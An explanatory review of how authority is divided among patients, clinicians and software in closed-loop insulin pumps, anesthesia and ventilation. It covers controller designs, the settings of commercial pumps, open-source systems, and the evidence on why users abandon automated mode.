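# Clinician and patient authority over closed-loop insulin delivery, anesthesia and ventilation

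## Closed-loop control and the ways authority can be divided

A closed-loop medical device measures something about a patient and adjusts treatment in response, without waiting for a person to act. Examples include insulin pumps that follow a glucose sensor, systems that infuse an anesthetic according to the brain's electrical activity, and ventilators that change their own settings as a patient's breathing or blood oxygen changes. People keep a good deal of authority over these devices, since they choose the goal, may step in, and have to take over when the automation stops. Designs differ in how much of this falls to the patient, a clinician or the software.

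### The loop and its disturbances

In closed-loop control, a sensor measures a variable in the patient, such as glucose. A controller, which is an algorithm, compares the measurement with a target and computes a dose or a setting. An actuator, usually a pump or a ventilator, delivers the dose or applies the setting. The patient's body responds, which changes the variable, and the sensor measures it again. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US device regulator, applies this scheme to anesthesia machines, ventilators, insulin systems and devices that regulate blood pressure or body temperature.

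Much automatic equipment does not perform physiological closed-loop control. A ventilator that holds the oxygen content of the inhaled gas at the value a clinician has set is regulating only its own output. If it raises the oxygen content because the patient's blood oxygen has dropped, it is regulating the patient's blood oxygen and has taken over a decision that a person would otherwise make. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction.

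A disturbance is anything other than the controller's own output that shifts the measured variable. A meal raises glucose. A surgical incision rouses an anesthetized patient, so a dose that was sufficient a minute earlier no longer is. A patient who starts to breathe harder, or whose lungs stiffen, changes what the ventilator has to supply. Von Platen and colleagues consider handling disturbances the main task of a closed loop, because clinicians seldom change a target, such as a blood oxygen saturation of 88 to 95%, once they have chosen it, while the patient's condition keeps changing.

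A clinician who reads the monitor and turns the dial also closes a loop. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes this kind of human control as irregular and intermittent. It stops when the clinician walks away. Automated systems respond steadily, but to very few variables. A doctor setting a ventilator may consider blood pressure, lung mechanics and how the heart and lungs interact, while the automatic systems that von Platen and colleagues reviewed in 2020 used only the standard ventilation measurements.

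### Type 1 diabetes in brief

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the tissues. More than nine million people have the condition, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023), and all of them need insulin for life. Too little insulin over years damages blood vessels, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycemia), which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness.

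Treatment copies the two ways a healthy pancreas releases insulin. Basal insulin is a continuous background supply, and a bolus is a single larger dose for a meal or a high glucose reading. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) gives 1 unit an hour as a typical basal rate and 15 units as the bolus that a large meal may require. A missed or mistaken mealtime bolus can therefore have a larger effect on blood glucose than half a day of careful basal adjustment.

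A continuous glucose sensor sits under the skin, measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and typically sends a reading every five minutes. Clinicians and researchers summarize these readings as time in range, the share of time that sensor glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). In a hybrid closed loop, the controller adjusts insulin between meals, but the user must still announce each meal and start the dose for it. A fully closed loop does not require meal announcements.

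### Two kinds of controller

The older and simpler design is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It computes the dose rate u at time t from the error e, here the measured value minus the target:

u(t) = kP · e(t) + kI · ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + kD · de(t)/dt

The constants kP, kI and kD set how strongly each term counts. The proportional term responds to the present error, so the higher the glucose, the higher the insulin dose. On its own, it often fails to bring glucose back to target. If an infection raises a patient's need for insulin, for example, the proportional term supplies the extra only while glucose stays above target. The integral term adds up past error and keeps growing while any error lasts. Bernhardsson and Åström point out in *Control System Design*, a set of engineering lectures, that if dose and glucose both settle to constant values, the lasting error must be zero,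 because any remaining error would keep the integral growing and the dose changing.

The derivative term responds to the rate of change. It acts as a straight-line forecast, and the ratio kD/kP sets how far ahead the forecast extends. For example, if glucose is 60 mg/dL above target and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, and the ratio is 30 minutes, the proportional and derivative terms together produce the same dose as they would for a steady error of 120 mg/dL.

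A delivered dose can't be taken back, so when the formula yields a negative number, the pump can only stop. In *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026) therefore put bounds on the integral term as well as on the pump. Without them, the integral would keep growing while the pump was at its limit and would distort the dose long after the error had reversed. Their controller has so far been tested only on simulated patients.

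Model predictive control (MPC) starts from a mathematical model of how the patient responds to treatment. At each step the controller uses the model to forecast the variable under different possible sequences of doses, and finds the sequence with the lowest cost. A common textbook form is:

minimize Σ (yₖ − r)² + λ Σ (Δuₖ)², subject to 0 ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max

Both sums run over the steps of the forecast. yₖ is the predicted value k steps ahead, r is the target, uₖ is the dose at that step, Δuₖ is its change from the previous step, and λ sets the penalty on abrupt changes. The device delivers only the first dose of the sequence, then takes a new measurement and solves the whole problem again. Designers can also change the cost function. Bequette and colleagues wanted one that treats low glucose as more dangerous than high glucose. Their controller also accounts for uncertainty in its forecasts and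 limits doses to keep the probability of hypoglycemia small.

*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* calls PID "purely reactive", which is slightly unfair because its derivative term responds to the glucose trend. But extending that trend in a straight line forecasts glucose poorly. Insulin given half an hour ago has had only part of its effect, so a reading that is still rising may soon fall. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model that can account for that insulin and, as *Coming of age* notes, for meals and manual doses. Bequette and colleagues, who build MPC controllers themselves, report that a head-to-head clinical trial favored MPC. The advantage lasts only as long as the model fits the patient, and a person's response to insulin changes over the day and with illness and exercise.

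The complaints about PID are much the same in anesthesia. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that PID may oscillate around the target, lag behind abrupt changes and become erratic when interference obliterates the signal, and calls model-based control "probably safer". Fuzzy logic, a less common approach, replaces the equations with graded if-then rules that imitate an experienced clinician.

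### Automated, manual and fallback modes

In automated mode, the controller adjusts treatment by itself. In manual mode, a person sets the dose, rate or setting, although the pump or ventilator still carries it out. A device enters fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops automating. Depending on its design, it might then hold the last setting, return to a preset one or stop delivery. Any change out of automated mode is an exit, and either the device or a person can start one. This matters because a person who chooses to switch has usually been looking at the situation, whereas the user may be doing something else when the device starts the exit.

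People who run automatic controllers often choose to switch them to manual. Bernhardsson and Åström quote a 1993 article on industrial plants in which more than 30% of installed controllers were operating in manual mode. That figure is old, and faulty equipment was also widespread in those plants, so it cannot be applied to medical practice, but it is a reason to ask how much of the time any closed-loop system actually runs in automatic mode.

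### Six powers over the loop

Authority over these devices includes at least six powers that a designer can assign separately, so the question of whether the person or the machine is in charge is too coarse.

Choosing the target comes first, since everything the controller does depends on it. Once a ventilator adjusts its own settings, choosing the target becomes a large part of the clinician's job. Some of the commercial insulin systems that Lakshman and colleagues compare let the user pick a target within limits, and others use a value or range the manufacturer has fixed. A device could also work out the target itself.

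A person may also have the power to announce disturbances, so that the dose goes in before the variable has moved. Engineers call this feedforward. The standard case is the mealtime bolus, which is as much a duty as a power, since a user who forgets it usually spends the next hours with high glucose. Bequette and colleagues tried to remove this duty with a controller that detects meals from the glucose trace and estimates their size. An anesthesiologist can likewise see that the surgeon is about to cut, while a loop that relies on brain signals alone has to wait for the patient's brain to respond.

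Dose limits constrain the controller whatever the target is. According to *Coming of age*, many insulin algorithms cap the delivery rate or the insulin on board (insulin already delivered that has not finished acting), or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling. Modern ventilator loops often have hard limits on the volume and pressure of each breath. Whoever sets these limits can in effect overrule the person who sets the target, because a controller at its limit will stop short of the target and stay there.

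A user can override a dose without ending the automation. All five families of commercial insulin system compared by Lakshman and colleagues allow the user to add a correction bolus while the loop keeps running. The user can always add insulin but cannot remove it, so the remedy for an excess is to eat. Bequette and colleagues observe that human intervention in trials of insulin loops consists almost entirely of extra carbohydrates.

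The power to switch to manual control is the broadest, but it is of little use to someone who lacks the skill, information or time to run the treatment by hand.

Normally only the manufacturer may change the algorithm, and companies keep the details of their insulin algorithms proprietary (*Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*). But from 2013, people with type 1 diabetes and their families, tired of waiting for commercial products, began to write open-source controllers and connect them to pumps and sensors already on the market. Templer (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, puts the number of users at over 2,000 and notes that each can customize the algorithm. In exchange, they give up the formal safety studies and regulatory approval that commercial devices have, although one descendant, Tidepool Loop, has since obtained clearance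 from the US regulator.

A system can automate more of one function without reducing human control over another. A fully closed-loop insulin pump doesn't require its user to announce meals, and it can still let the user choose the glucose target. A hybrid pump may require an announcement at every meal yet offer no choice of target.

### Insulin, anesthesia and ventilation compared

A sensible division of authority depends on how quickly things go wrong, how soon a correction takes effect, how reliable the sensor is, and who is there to notice a problem.

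| | Insulin delivery | Anesthesia | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Low glucose: minutes to hours. High glucose: mostly years, but hours if insulin stops altogether | Low blood pressure, or waking during surgery: minutes | Low blood oxygen: minutes. Lung injury from the ventilator: hours to days |
| Delay between dose and effect | Templer: starts at 10–15 minutes, strongest at 40–60 minutes, lasts up to 4–6 hours | A few minutes at most for common intravenous drugs | From the next breath to several minutes |
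| Sensor | Glucose under the skin, behind blood glucose | Score computed from brain activity | Oxygen through the skin, carbon dioxide in exhaled gas |
| Who is watching | The patient, perhaps asleep, or a parent | An anesthesiologist in the room | A nurse, often with several patients |

Insulin has by far the longest delay, and Bequette and colleagues put its peak effect even later, at around 75 minutes. When a mistake appears on the screen, much of the excess insulin may not yet have taken effect, and a human takeover can only prevent more from being delivered. An anesthetic dose cannot be taken back either, but the usual drugs wear off quickly once the infusion stops. A ventilator setting is the easiest to reverse. A human takeover in the operating room or intensive care unit can therefore help a great deal within minutes, if someone qualified is present.

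None of the sensors measures exactly what the clinician cares about. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automated delivery of blood pressure drugs, holds that no algorithm can make up for unreliable data. Electric surgical instruments and muscle relaxants can both distort the bispectral index, the 0-to-100 score that most anesthesia loops follow. In ventilation, carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas tracks carbon dioxide in the blood less closely as the lungs get sicker. Sensors placed inside the artery could measure blood carbon dioxide continuously, but von Platen and colleagues report that they are no longer sold.

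Human supervision can also change with the technology. Castañeda and colleagues say one benefit of closed-loop anesthesia is that one anesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. Patients would then lose the constant presence of their own anesthetist, which now makes anesthesia the most closely watched of the three settings.

Glucose sensor readings lag blood glucose by 5 to 10 minutes, and signal processing can add another 5 to 10. When a sleeper rolls onto the sensor, the pressure lowers the reading, and the controller may withhold insulin that the patient needs. The reading rises sharply when the sleeper rolls off, and an algorithm can misclassify the rise as a meal and deliver too much insulin. A detection method from Bequette and colleagues caught 88% of these events over 1,125 nights. The only person with authority over the pump was probably asleep during the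 events it missed.

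## How insulin pumps compute doses and which settings users control

An insulin pump in automated mode computes a new dose about every five minutes. Commercial systems follow similar steps, but they differ in which values the user or clinician enters, which the software derives from the patient's insulin history, and which the manufacturer fixes. A setting that strongly affects one pump may therefore have no effect on another.

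### One five-minute cycle

Clinicians derive a pump's starting settings from the user's total daily insulin, using rules of thumb such as those in NHS Forth Valley's *Easy to Start, Easy to Adjust for Optimised Outcome* (2026), a guide to Tandem pumps. Half of the total is basal insulin, which is 1.04 units an hour for someone who needs 50 units a day. Dividing 1,700 by the total gives the sensitivity factor, also called the correction factor, which for this person means one unit should lower glucose by 34 mg/dL. Dividing 450 by the total gives the meal ratio, here one unit for every 9 grams of carbohydrate.

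The controller in this example is a simplified one that aims for 110 mg/dL. Its gains are illustrative and match no commercial product.

1. The sensor reports 190 mg/dL, and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute.
2. The controller extends that trend for 30 minutes and predicts 220 mg/dL, which is 110 above target. At 34 mg/dL per unit, the full correction is 3.2 units.
3. The user took a 5-unit bolus three hours ago. If insulin wears off in a straight line over five hours, the insulin on board is 5 × (1 − 3/5) = 2.0 units. Subtracting it leaves 1.2 units.
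4. The forecast may be wrong, so the controller proposes only an eighth of that amount now, 0.15 units. It adds 0.09 units, which is five minutes' worth of basal insulin, for a total of 0.24.
5. A safety limit caps delivery at four times the basal rate, or 0.35 units per cycle. The proposed dose is below the cap.
6. The pump delivers 0.24 units, and the controller adds the part above basal to the insulin on board.

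The last step matters because insulin acts slowly, so the next reading will be almost the same. Without this record, the controller would treat the same high reading as a new problem every five minutes.

The third step has the largest effect on the dose. With the same glucose reading and trend, the result depends on how much earlier insulin is still active:

| Insulin on board | Correction still needed | Proposed dose | Delivered dose |
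|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 3.2 units | 0.49 units | 0.35 units (capped) |
| 2.0 units | 1.2 units | 0.24 units | 0.24 units |
| 4.0 units | None | Below zero | 0 |

In the last row, the pump stops delivering insulin while glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising, because the earlier dose should be more than enough. A user could easily mistake this for a malfunction.

Subtracting the remaining insulin as a single amount is crude, because insulin does not wear off at a constant rate and the glucose trend already reflects the insulin acting at the moment. A controller with a proper model instead forecasts the remaining insulin's effect minute by minute.

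### How the designs differ

The MiniMed 670G became the first commercial hybrid closed loop when FDA approved it in September 2016. It uses PID control with insulin feedback. Plain PID control looks only at glucose. Insulin feedback subtracts a term for the insulin already in the body:

u(t) = u_PID(t) − γ · Î(t)

Here u_PID is the dose from the ordinary formula, Î is the estimated insulin level, and γ sets how strongly that estimate reduces the dose. This reduction does roughly the same job as the third step above. The 670G adjusts only basal insulin and always targets 120 mg/dL. Boughton and Hovorka (2021), in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, considered such a fixed target unsuitable for people who want tighter control, including pregnant women.

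Its successor, the 780G, keeps the PID core and adds automatic correction boluses. According to a pump comparison by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes care and education specialists, the 780G can give these boluses as often as every five minutes when glucose is above 120 mg/dL, and the user can turn the feature off. Fuchs and Hovorka (2021), in *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, describe the added component as fuzzy logic, while Lakshman and colleagues call it model-based. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily determine which description is right.

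Users of the 780G can make it more aggressive by shortening its insulin action time, the period over which the software counts a dose as active. In the worked example, at any setting of three hours or less, the software would treat the earlier bolus as used up and double the proposed dose. The 780G's most aggressive setting, two hours, is best understood as a way to tune the controller rather than an estimate of how long insulin lasts, since injected insulin can act for four to six hours.

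Tandem's Control-IQ, now sold in an updated version called Control-IQ+, aims for a range instead of a single value. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and raises or lowers the user's programmed basal rates to keep the forecast between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. If the forecast exceeds 180, the pump can also give an automatic correction bolus, at most once an hour. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* explains that the software calculates this bolus from the user's own settings, with a target of 110 mg/dL, and delivers 60% of the result. With the numbers in the worked example, the bolus would be about 0.7 units, and it would rise to 1.0 unit if the user changed the sensitivity factor from 34 to 30. Control-IQ users can therefore directly influence automatic corrections, which 780G users cannot.

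CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 both use model predictive control. CamAPS FX, developed at the University of Cambridge, runs as a phone app. It starts from the user's weight and total daily insulin, then learns how insulin needs vary over the day and after meals. Omnipod 5 forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead. According to *The Omnipod® 5 algorithm*, published by its manufacturer, Insulet, the software sets the basal requirement, called the Adaptive Rate, at half of the total daily insulin. It updates this rate whenever the user changes the Pod, the disposable pump worn on the skin.

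The documents differ on whether Omnipod 5 gives automatic boluses. FDA's decision summary of December 2025, which appears in Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, mentions "autocorrection boluses", whereas ADCES says it gives none. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, because Omnipod 5 delivers all its automated insulin as tiny doses every five minutes, and a larger one could count as either a bolus or a higher basal rate.

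The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start. It then adapts both basal insulin and corrections to the glucose patterns it records. Users announce a meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual for them, and the software works out the dose. They can't give a manual bolus, unlike users of the five families of system that Lakshman and colleagues compared.

twiist, whose automation comes from the open-source program Loop, is much closer to a conventional pump. It forecasts six hours ahead and adjusts the programmed basal rates toward the middle of a range that the user has chosen. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that the algorithm also draws on the user's sensitivity factors and likens the design to Control-IQ+. Users can also indicate how fast a meal will be absorbed by choosing a lollipop (30 minutes), a taco (3 hours) or a pizza (5 hours), or by entering a time.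 No other system in the ADCES comparison offers this kind of input.

### Who sets what

In the table below, "user" means the user or clinician can change the value. "Device" means the software calculates the value and users can't change it in automated mode. "Boluses only" marks a setting that affects the doses a user starts but has no direct effect on automatic delivery. The meal ratio is a "boluses only" setting in every system that has one.

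| System | Target, mg/dL | Basal rates | Meal ratio | Sensitivity factor | Insulin action time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Locked at 120 | Device | User | Device | User |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120; one for the whole day | Device | User | Device | User, 2–8 hours |
| Control-IQ+ | Locked range, 112.5–160 | User | User | User | Locked at 5 hours |
| CamAPS FX | About 80–200; up to 48 periods a day | Device | User | Device | Device |
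| Omnipod 5 | 100–150 in steps of 10; several a day | Device after the first Pod | User | Boluses only | Boluses only, 2–6 hours |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130; up to two a day | Device | No setting | No setting | No setting |
| twiist | Any range within 87–180; several a day | User | User | User | None listed as affecting automation |

For the five systems now sold in the US, the targets and the treatment of basal rates come from the July 2026 ADCES comparison. The rows for the 670G and CamAPS FX, and the insulin action times, come from the 2021 and 2023 reviews, so later software may differ. Omnipod 5's 100 mg/dL target is available only in the US.

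Two pumps can give a setting the same name but use it differently. Omnipod 5 users can enter a maximum basal rate, but Insulet notes that it has no effect on the automated algorithm. On twiist, the maximum basal rate caps automatic delivery. The effect of programmed basal rates also varies between pumps. Insulet's *Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) lists choosing a basal profile among the app's functions, but once automation has started, changing the profile does not change what the algorithm delivers. If a clinician raises overnight basal rates because a patient wakes with high glucose, the change will affect automated delivery on Control-IQ+ but not on Omnipod 5.

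Users can, however, indirectly influence Omnipod 5's automated delivery, because it depends on total daily insulin, which includes the boluses they give. Stronger bolus settings or more regular boluses raise the total and therefore the Adaptive Rate. Skipping meal boluses lowers the total, so the software may underestimate how much background insulin the person needs.

Most systems also let users change the glucose target temporarily, typically for exercise. The temporary target on the 780G is 150 mg/dL and turns automatic corrections off. The Activity feature on Omnipod 5 also aims for 150 and cuts automated doses by about half. Control-IQ+ targets 140 to 160 for exercise and 112.5 to 120 for sleep. The sleep range is narrower, but the sleep setting also disables automatic boluses, so only basal insulin can bring a high reading down. CamAPS FX has a Boost mode that raises insulin delivery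 by about 35% and an Ease-off mode that lowers it by about the same amount. The iLet has no activity setting, although users can pause insulin for a chosen period.

The glucose target is the easiest of these settings to understand, and it has a large effect. For Omnipod 5, Insulet estimated that a target of 100 mg/dL would give 2.5 percentage points more time in range than 110, and 20.8 points more than 150. The second figure needs caution because people who choose a target of 150 probably differ from those who choose a low one. Insulet compared simulated results with those of actual users and did not adjust for their other settings or how often they took boluses. FDA cleared the 100 mg/dL option without a new clinical study, relying on simulations of 125 virtual patients and data from 32,332 users.

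The pump also lets users change more than its instructions allow. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* warns that "only your healthcare provider can determine and help you adjust" basal rates, meal ratios and sensitivity factors. But Cambridge University Hospitals gives patients with the same family of pump a list of settings they can adjust themselves, including these three, and offers the diabetes team's help with decisions. Users can also store up to six personal profiles, for example one for work and one for days off. In practice, patients and clinicians divide control of the settings through training and agreement, but the software enforces the manufacturer's limits on both.

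### Limits on automatic delivery

Insulin pumps could automatically withhold insulin before they could automatically add it, according to Lakshman and colleagues. A pump released in 2009 stopped delivery when glucose fell below a threshold, and one from 2015 stopped it when the software predicted low glucose. The 670G could then raise basal insulin as well as lower it, and the 780G could also give correction boluses. Caution about automatic increases makes sense because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

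Current systems limit increases in several ways:

- Omnipod 5 can raise delivery to at most four times the Adaptive Rate. The limit is tighter on the first Pod, before the software has any insulin history.
- Control-IQ+ delivers only 60% of a calculated automatic bolus and waits at least an hour before the next.
- twiist can't exceed the maximum basal rate that the user has set. ADCES recommends setting it to five times the highest programmed basal rate.
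- The 780G has its own maximum and minimum delivery limits, which can trigger a change to a reduced form of automation.

Withholding insulin has fewer restrictions. An older Omnipod 5 guide, archived by FCC.report, states that the pump always pauses delivery when sensor glucose is below 60 mg/dL.

Suppose the sensor in the worked example reads far too high for an hour and the controller delivers as much insulin as the cap allows. With a cap of four times the basal rate, the user receives about 3.1 units more than usual, enough to lower glucose by roughly 106 mg/dL. A cap of eight times the basal rate would allow 7.3 extra units and a fall of almost 250 mg/dL, which would be life-threatening from most starting glucose levels. The cap limits the dose even when the sensor or forecast is wrong, because it does not depend on either.

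The same cap makes a missed meal bolus hard to make up for. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate needs 6.7 units at this person's ratio. Automatic delivery at the cap would take more than two hours to supply that much above basal, and the last of that insulin would act for hours afterward. This is one reason hybrid systems still depend on the user to start mealtime doses.

A cap tied to insulin history can also fall when the user skips boluses. If the person in the example skipped enough boluses to bring total daily insulin down from 50 to 40 units, the Omnipod 5 limit would drop from 4.2 to 3.3 units an hour. The pump could then deliver less insulin for automatic corrections just when the user relied on them more. Insulet acknowledges the underlying problem and recommends regular boluses to address it.

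twiist leaves the limit to the user and the clinician. Bellini reports that clinicians who know the system raise the maximum basal rate to correct high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely take boluses. That's useful for someone who often forgets them, but it also widens the range of possible error. With the other pumps, users must accept the manufacturer's judgment of how much automatic insulin is too much.

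### Open-source systems

Users of the three main open-source systems, Loop, OpenAPS and AndroidAPS, can change the algorithm itself without a company's approval. They can rewrite the forecast, raise or remove a cap, or decide what the software does when sensor readings stop.

Users with this freedom take on work that a manufacturer would otherwise do. Boughton and Hovorka point out that users must be able to build and maintain their own system, although other users help. They add that developers can release improvements faster because they need not wait for regulatory approval. Lakshman and colleagues found that self-built systems still appealed to confident users after commercial ones became available, partly because the self-built systems cost less. In a randomized trial, one version of AndroidAPS controlled glucose better than a sensor and a pump that did not automate dosing.

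With open-source systems, a doctor may prescribe the insulin, pump and sensor and remain responsible for the patient's care, while the patient runs dosing software that the doctor has not chosen and no regulator has reviewed. In early 2021, Boughton and Hovorka wrote that the proper role of health professionals was still under debate. The following year, an international consensus statement in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* supported the use of open-source systems in clinical care and gave clinicians guidance on using them. This support is sensible because patients who hide the software from the clinic lose medical advice on the settings and are no safer. Clinicians can still help with basal rates, targets and plans for failures even if they cannot vouch for the code.

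The nonprofit company Tidepool developed the cleared version of Loop, and technology from that version now runs twiist. Bringing Loop to market under regulation gave companies control over the code and the permitted range of each setting, so a twiist user can't choose a general target below 87 mg/dL. Users kept unusually broad control over the settings, including the limit on automatic delivery.

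### Products in late 2026

ADCES compared five systems in July 2026: the MiniMed 780G, Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi (which share Control-IQ+), Omnipod 5, the iLet and twiist. The comparison did not include CamAPS FX, which is licensed in Europe for children from age one and for use in pregnancy.

MiniMed, formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, has added two pumps to its range. One is the MiniMed Flex, which has no screen and is about half the size of the 780G. Users control it from a phone app. In March, MiniMed (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared the Flex for people aged seven and older with type 1 diabetes and for adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin. It went on sale in the US on June 17 (MiniMed, 2026). Its SmartGuard algorithm is from the same family as the 780G's, so the new design changes how people operate the pump more than what they can set.

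The MiniMed Fit attaches to the skin without tubing and also uses SmartGuard, which gives automatic corrections as often as every five minutes. MiniMed (2026) announced its clearance on November 16 for people aged seven and older with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The company expects to begin a phased US launch in spring 2027. MiniMed is also testing an algorithm called Vivera, which makes meal announcements optional and accepts a target as low as 90 mg/dL.

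Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* also describes a new cartridge and infusion set that let users wear the existing Mobi pump without tubing, with a full US launch planned for the first half of 2027. Tandem Diabetes Care announced earlier in the year that Control-IQ+ had become the first commercially available automated system with US clearance for pregnancy in type 1 diabetes. European approval for pregnancy and for adults with type 2 diabetes followed in June, and Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) expected to begin selling the Mobi in some European countries in the second half of the year. In October, the FDA extended twiist's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin.

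## When an insulin system stops automating and the patient must take over

A pump can automate insulin only while it has recent glucose readings and its controller stays within its limits. When either condition fails, the pump exits automated mode and the user has to do more of the work, often at short notice. The MiniMed 670G exited so often that many of its early users stopped using automation.

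### What makes a pump exit

The simplest reason a system stops automating is a missing glucose reading. The sensor may have come loose or lost its wireless connection, or it may still be warming up after a change. The 670G could also stop automating because the user had missed a calibration. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the 670G's sensor needed two to four fingerstick calibrations a day, and users also needed a fingerstick before dosing. Boughton and Hovorka put the total at four to six fingersticks a day.

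Systems also stop automating when the controller reaches a limit. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues, 2020) lists the limits for each system. The 670G could stay at its maximum basal delivery for four hours and at its minimum for two and a half. Both limits make sense. If four hours of maximum delivery have not brought glucose down, the insulin may not be reaching the body, or the sensor may be reading too high. If the pump has withheld insulin for hours, the sensor may be reading too low, and the user may be running short of insulin.

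The rule for high glucose can also end automation after an ordinary lapse. Someone who forgets the bolus for lunch may have high glucose all afternoon, with the controller delivering insulin at its maximum rate, until the 670G exits automated mode. The person who missed the bolus then has to take over with glucose already high.

An analysis of 31 participants aged 14 to 26 in the 670G's pivotal trial found that exits from automated mode came mainly from sensor alerts, insulin delivery alerts and high glucose. After two weeks in manual mode, participants had automation available at home for three months. Their use of it fell from 87% of the time to 72%, although their glucose control had improved. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years of Age*, a three-month study of 105 children, found that the pump exited automated mode 5.8 times a week, with prolonged high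 glucose again among the main causes.

The 780G allows more time at the delivery limits, with seven hours at the maximum and three to six at the minimum. For Control-IQ and CamAPS FX, Boughton and colleagues list caps on insulin delivered over 2 or 24 hours, but no limit on how long delivery can stay low.

### What the pump does next

Most pumps return to the basal rates the user or clinician programmed. Control-IQ+, CamAPS FX and twiist do this when sensor readings stop, and they resume automation when the readings return. The 780G first delivers a fixed rate based on recent insulin use, for up to four hours, before it switches to manual mode. The 670G did the same for only 90 minutes. Omnipod 5 enters a limited form of automation that no longer responds to glucose and delivers the lower of the programmed rate and its own Adaptive Rate. The iLet has no programmed rates, so the user enters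 fingerstick values and the pump doses from those.

Programmed basal rates therefore matter even on pumps whose controllers do not normally use them. A growing child may need far more insulin than a year ago, and nobody will notice that the rates programmed on such a pump are out of date until the automation stops. Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, advise clinics to review all pump settings for this reason.

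Meal settings can cause the opposite problem. Vijayanand and colleagues note that young people on hybrid systems generally need a meal ratio about 15% stronger than in manual mode, because insulin feedback makes the controller reduce delivery after a bolus. Manual mode doesn't make this reduction, so keeping the stronger ratio can lead to too much insulin. For the person in the earlier worked example, a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate would call for 6.7 units at the ordinary ratio and about 7.7 at the stronger one. The extra unit could lower glucose by 34 mg/dL, with the programmed basal insulin still running.

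Leaving automated mode can also change which readings the user may rely on. MiniMed warns 780G users not to base treatment decisions, including boluses, on sensor values in manual mode, although the pump uses the sensor value to calculate a bolus in automated mode. A user whose pump has just left automated mode therefore needs a fingerstick before correcting a high reading, even if the sensor is working.

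### Why people stopped using the 670G's automation

Vijayanand and colleagues followed 71 children who started automation on the 670G at Perth Children's Hospital between 2019 and 2021. Ten stopped using it, six of them within six months. The hospital had trained its staff, checked each child's manual settings beforehand and reviewed pump data with families during the first four weeks, so poor preparation probably doesn't explain why they stopped.

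The researchers had enough sensor data to analyze 52 of the children. Automation was running 78% of the time at four weeks, 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Sensor wear fell less, from 85% of the time at four weeks to 79% at six months, so it explains only part of the decline in automation. Automated time also varied more between children, with the standard deviation rising from 21 to 34 percentage points, as some families kept the automation on nearly all the time and others almost abandoned it.

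The children still benefited on average. Time in range rose from 59.8% to 67.6% at three months and was 65.6% at six. Of the 38 families who answered a questionnaire, 32 reported better glucose control. When asked what they liked least, 12 named frequent exits from automation, 12 parents' loss of remote monitoring, 10 alarms that disturbed sleep and 9 the fixed glucose target. Five respondents had stopped using automation and mainly blamed alarms, lost sleep, the work involved and the effect on daily life, but five is too few to rank those reasons.

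Results were worse in the US. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed young people aged 2 to 25 who started the 670G as part of their ordinary care. Of the 92 participants, 28 stopped using automation within six months, and 21 of those 28 also stopped using the sensor. Time in automation fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, but time in range rose from 50.7% to 56.9%. These figures come from a summary by Diabetes Research Connection, a research charity.

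So many users also gave up the sensor that wearing and calibrating it seems to have been a large part of the burden. Boughton and Hovorka cite another study in which a third of users gave up automation within a year. They name calibrations, alarms and the effort of avoiding exits from automation as contributing factors, so users had the new task of keeping the automation running in a system meant to reduce their work.

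Older users spent more time with automation running. In a US study of 276 people, reported by the medical news site the limbic, automation ran 85% of the time in adults aged 60 and over and 79% of the time in those aged 26 to 49, and both figures held steady for a year. In children and young adults up to 25, automation ran 71% of the time, and this figure declined over the year.

Some young people kept using automation, though. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020) followed patients in Qatar who switched directly from injections to the 670G. After a year, automation was running 85.6% of the time, and nobody had dropped out. These patients had never used a pump, so they had no habits of manual pump control to return to, and they were comparing the 670G with several injections a day. Either could help explain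 why they kept using automation, as could the clinic's support, but a study of one clinic without a comparison group can't separate these explanations.

### The 670G against its successor

The best evidence on how much the design itself contributed comes from FLAIR (Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation), a randomized trial that Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults*. The trial compared the 670G with the system that became the 780G, using the same pump and sensor and changing only the software between periods.
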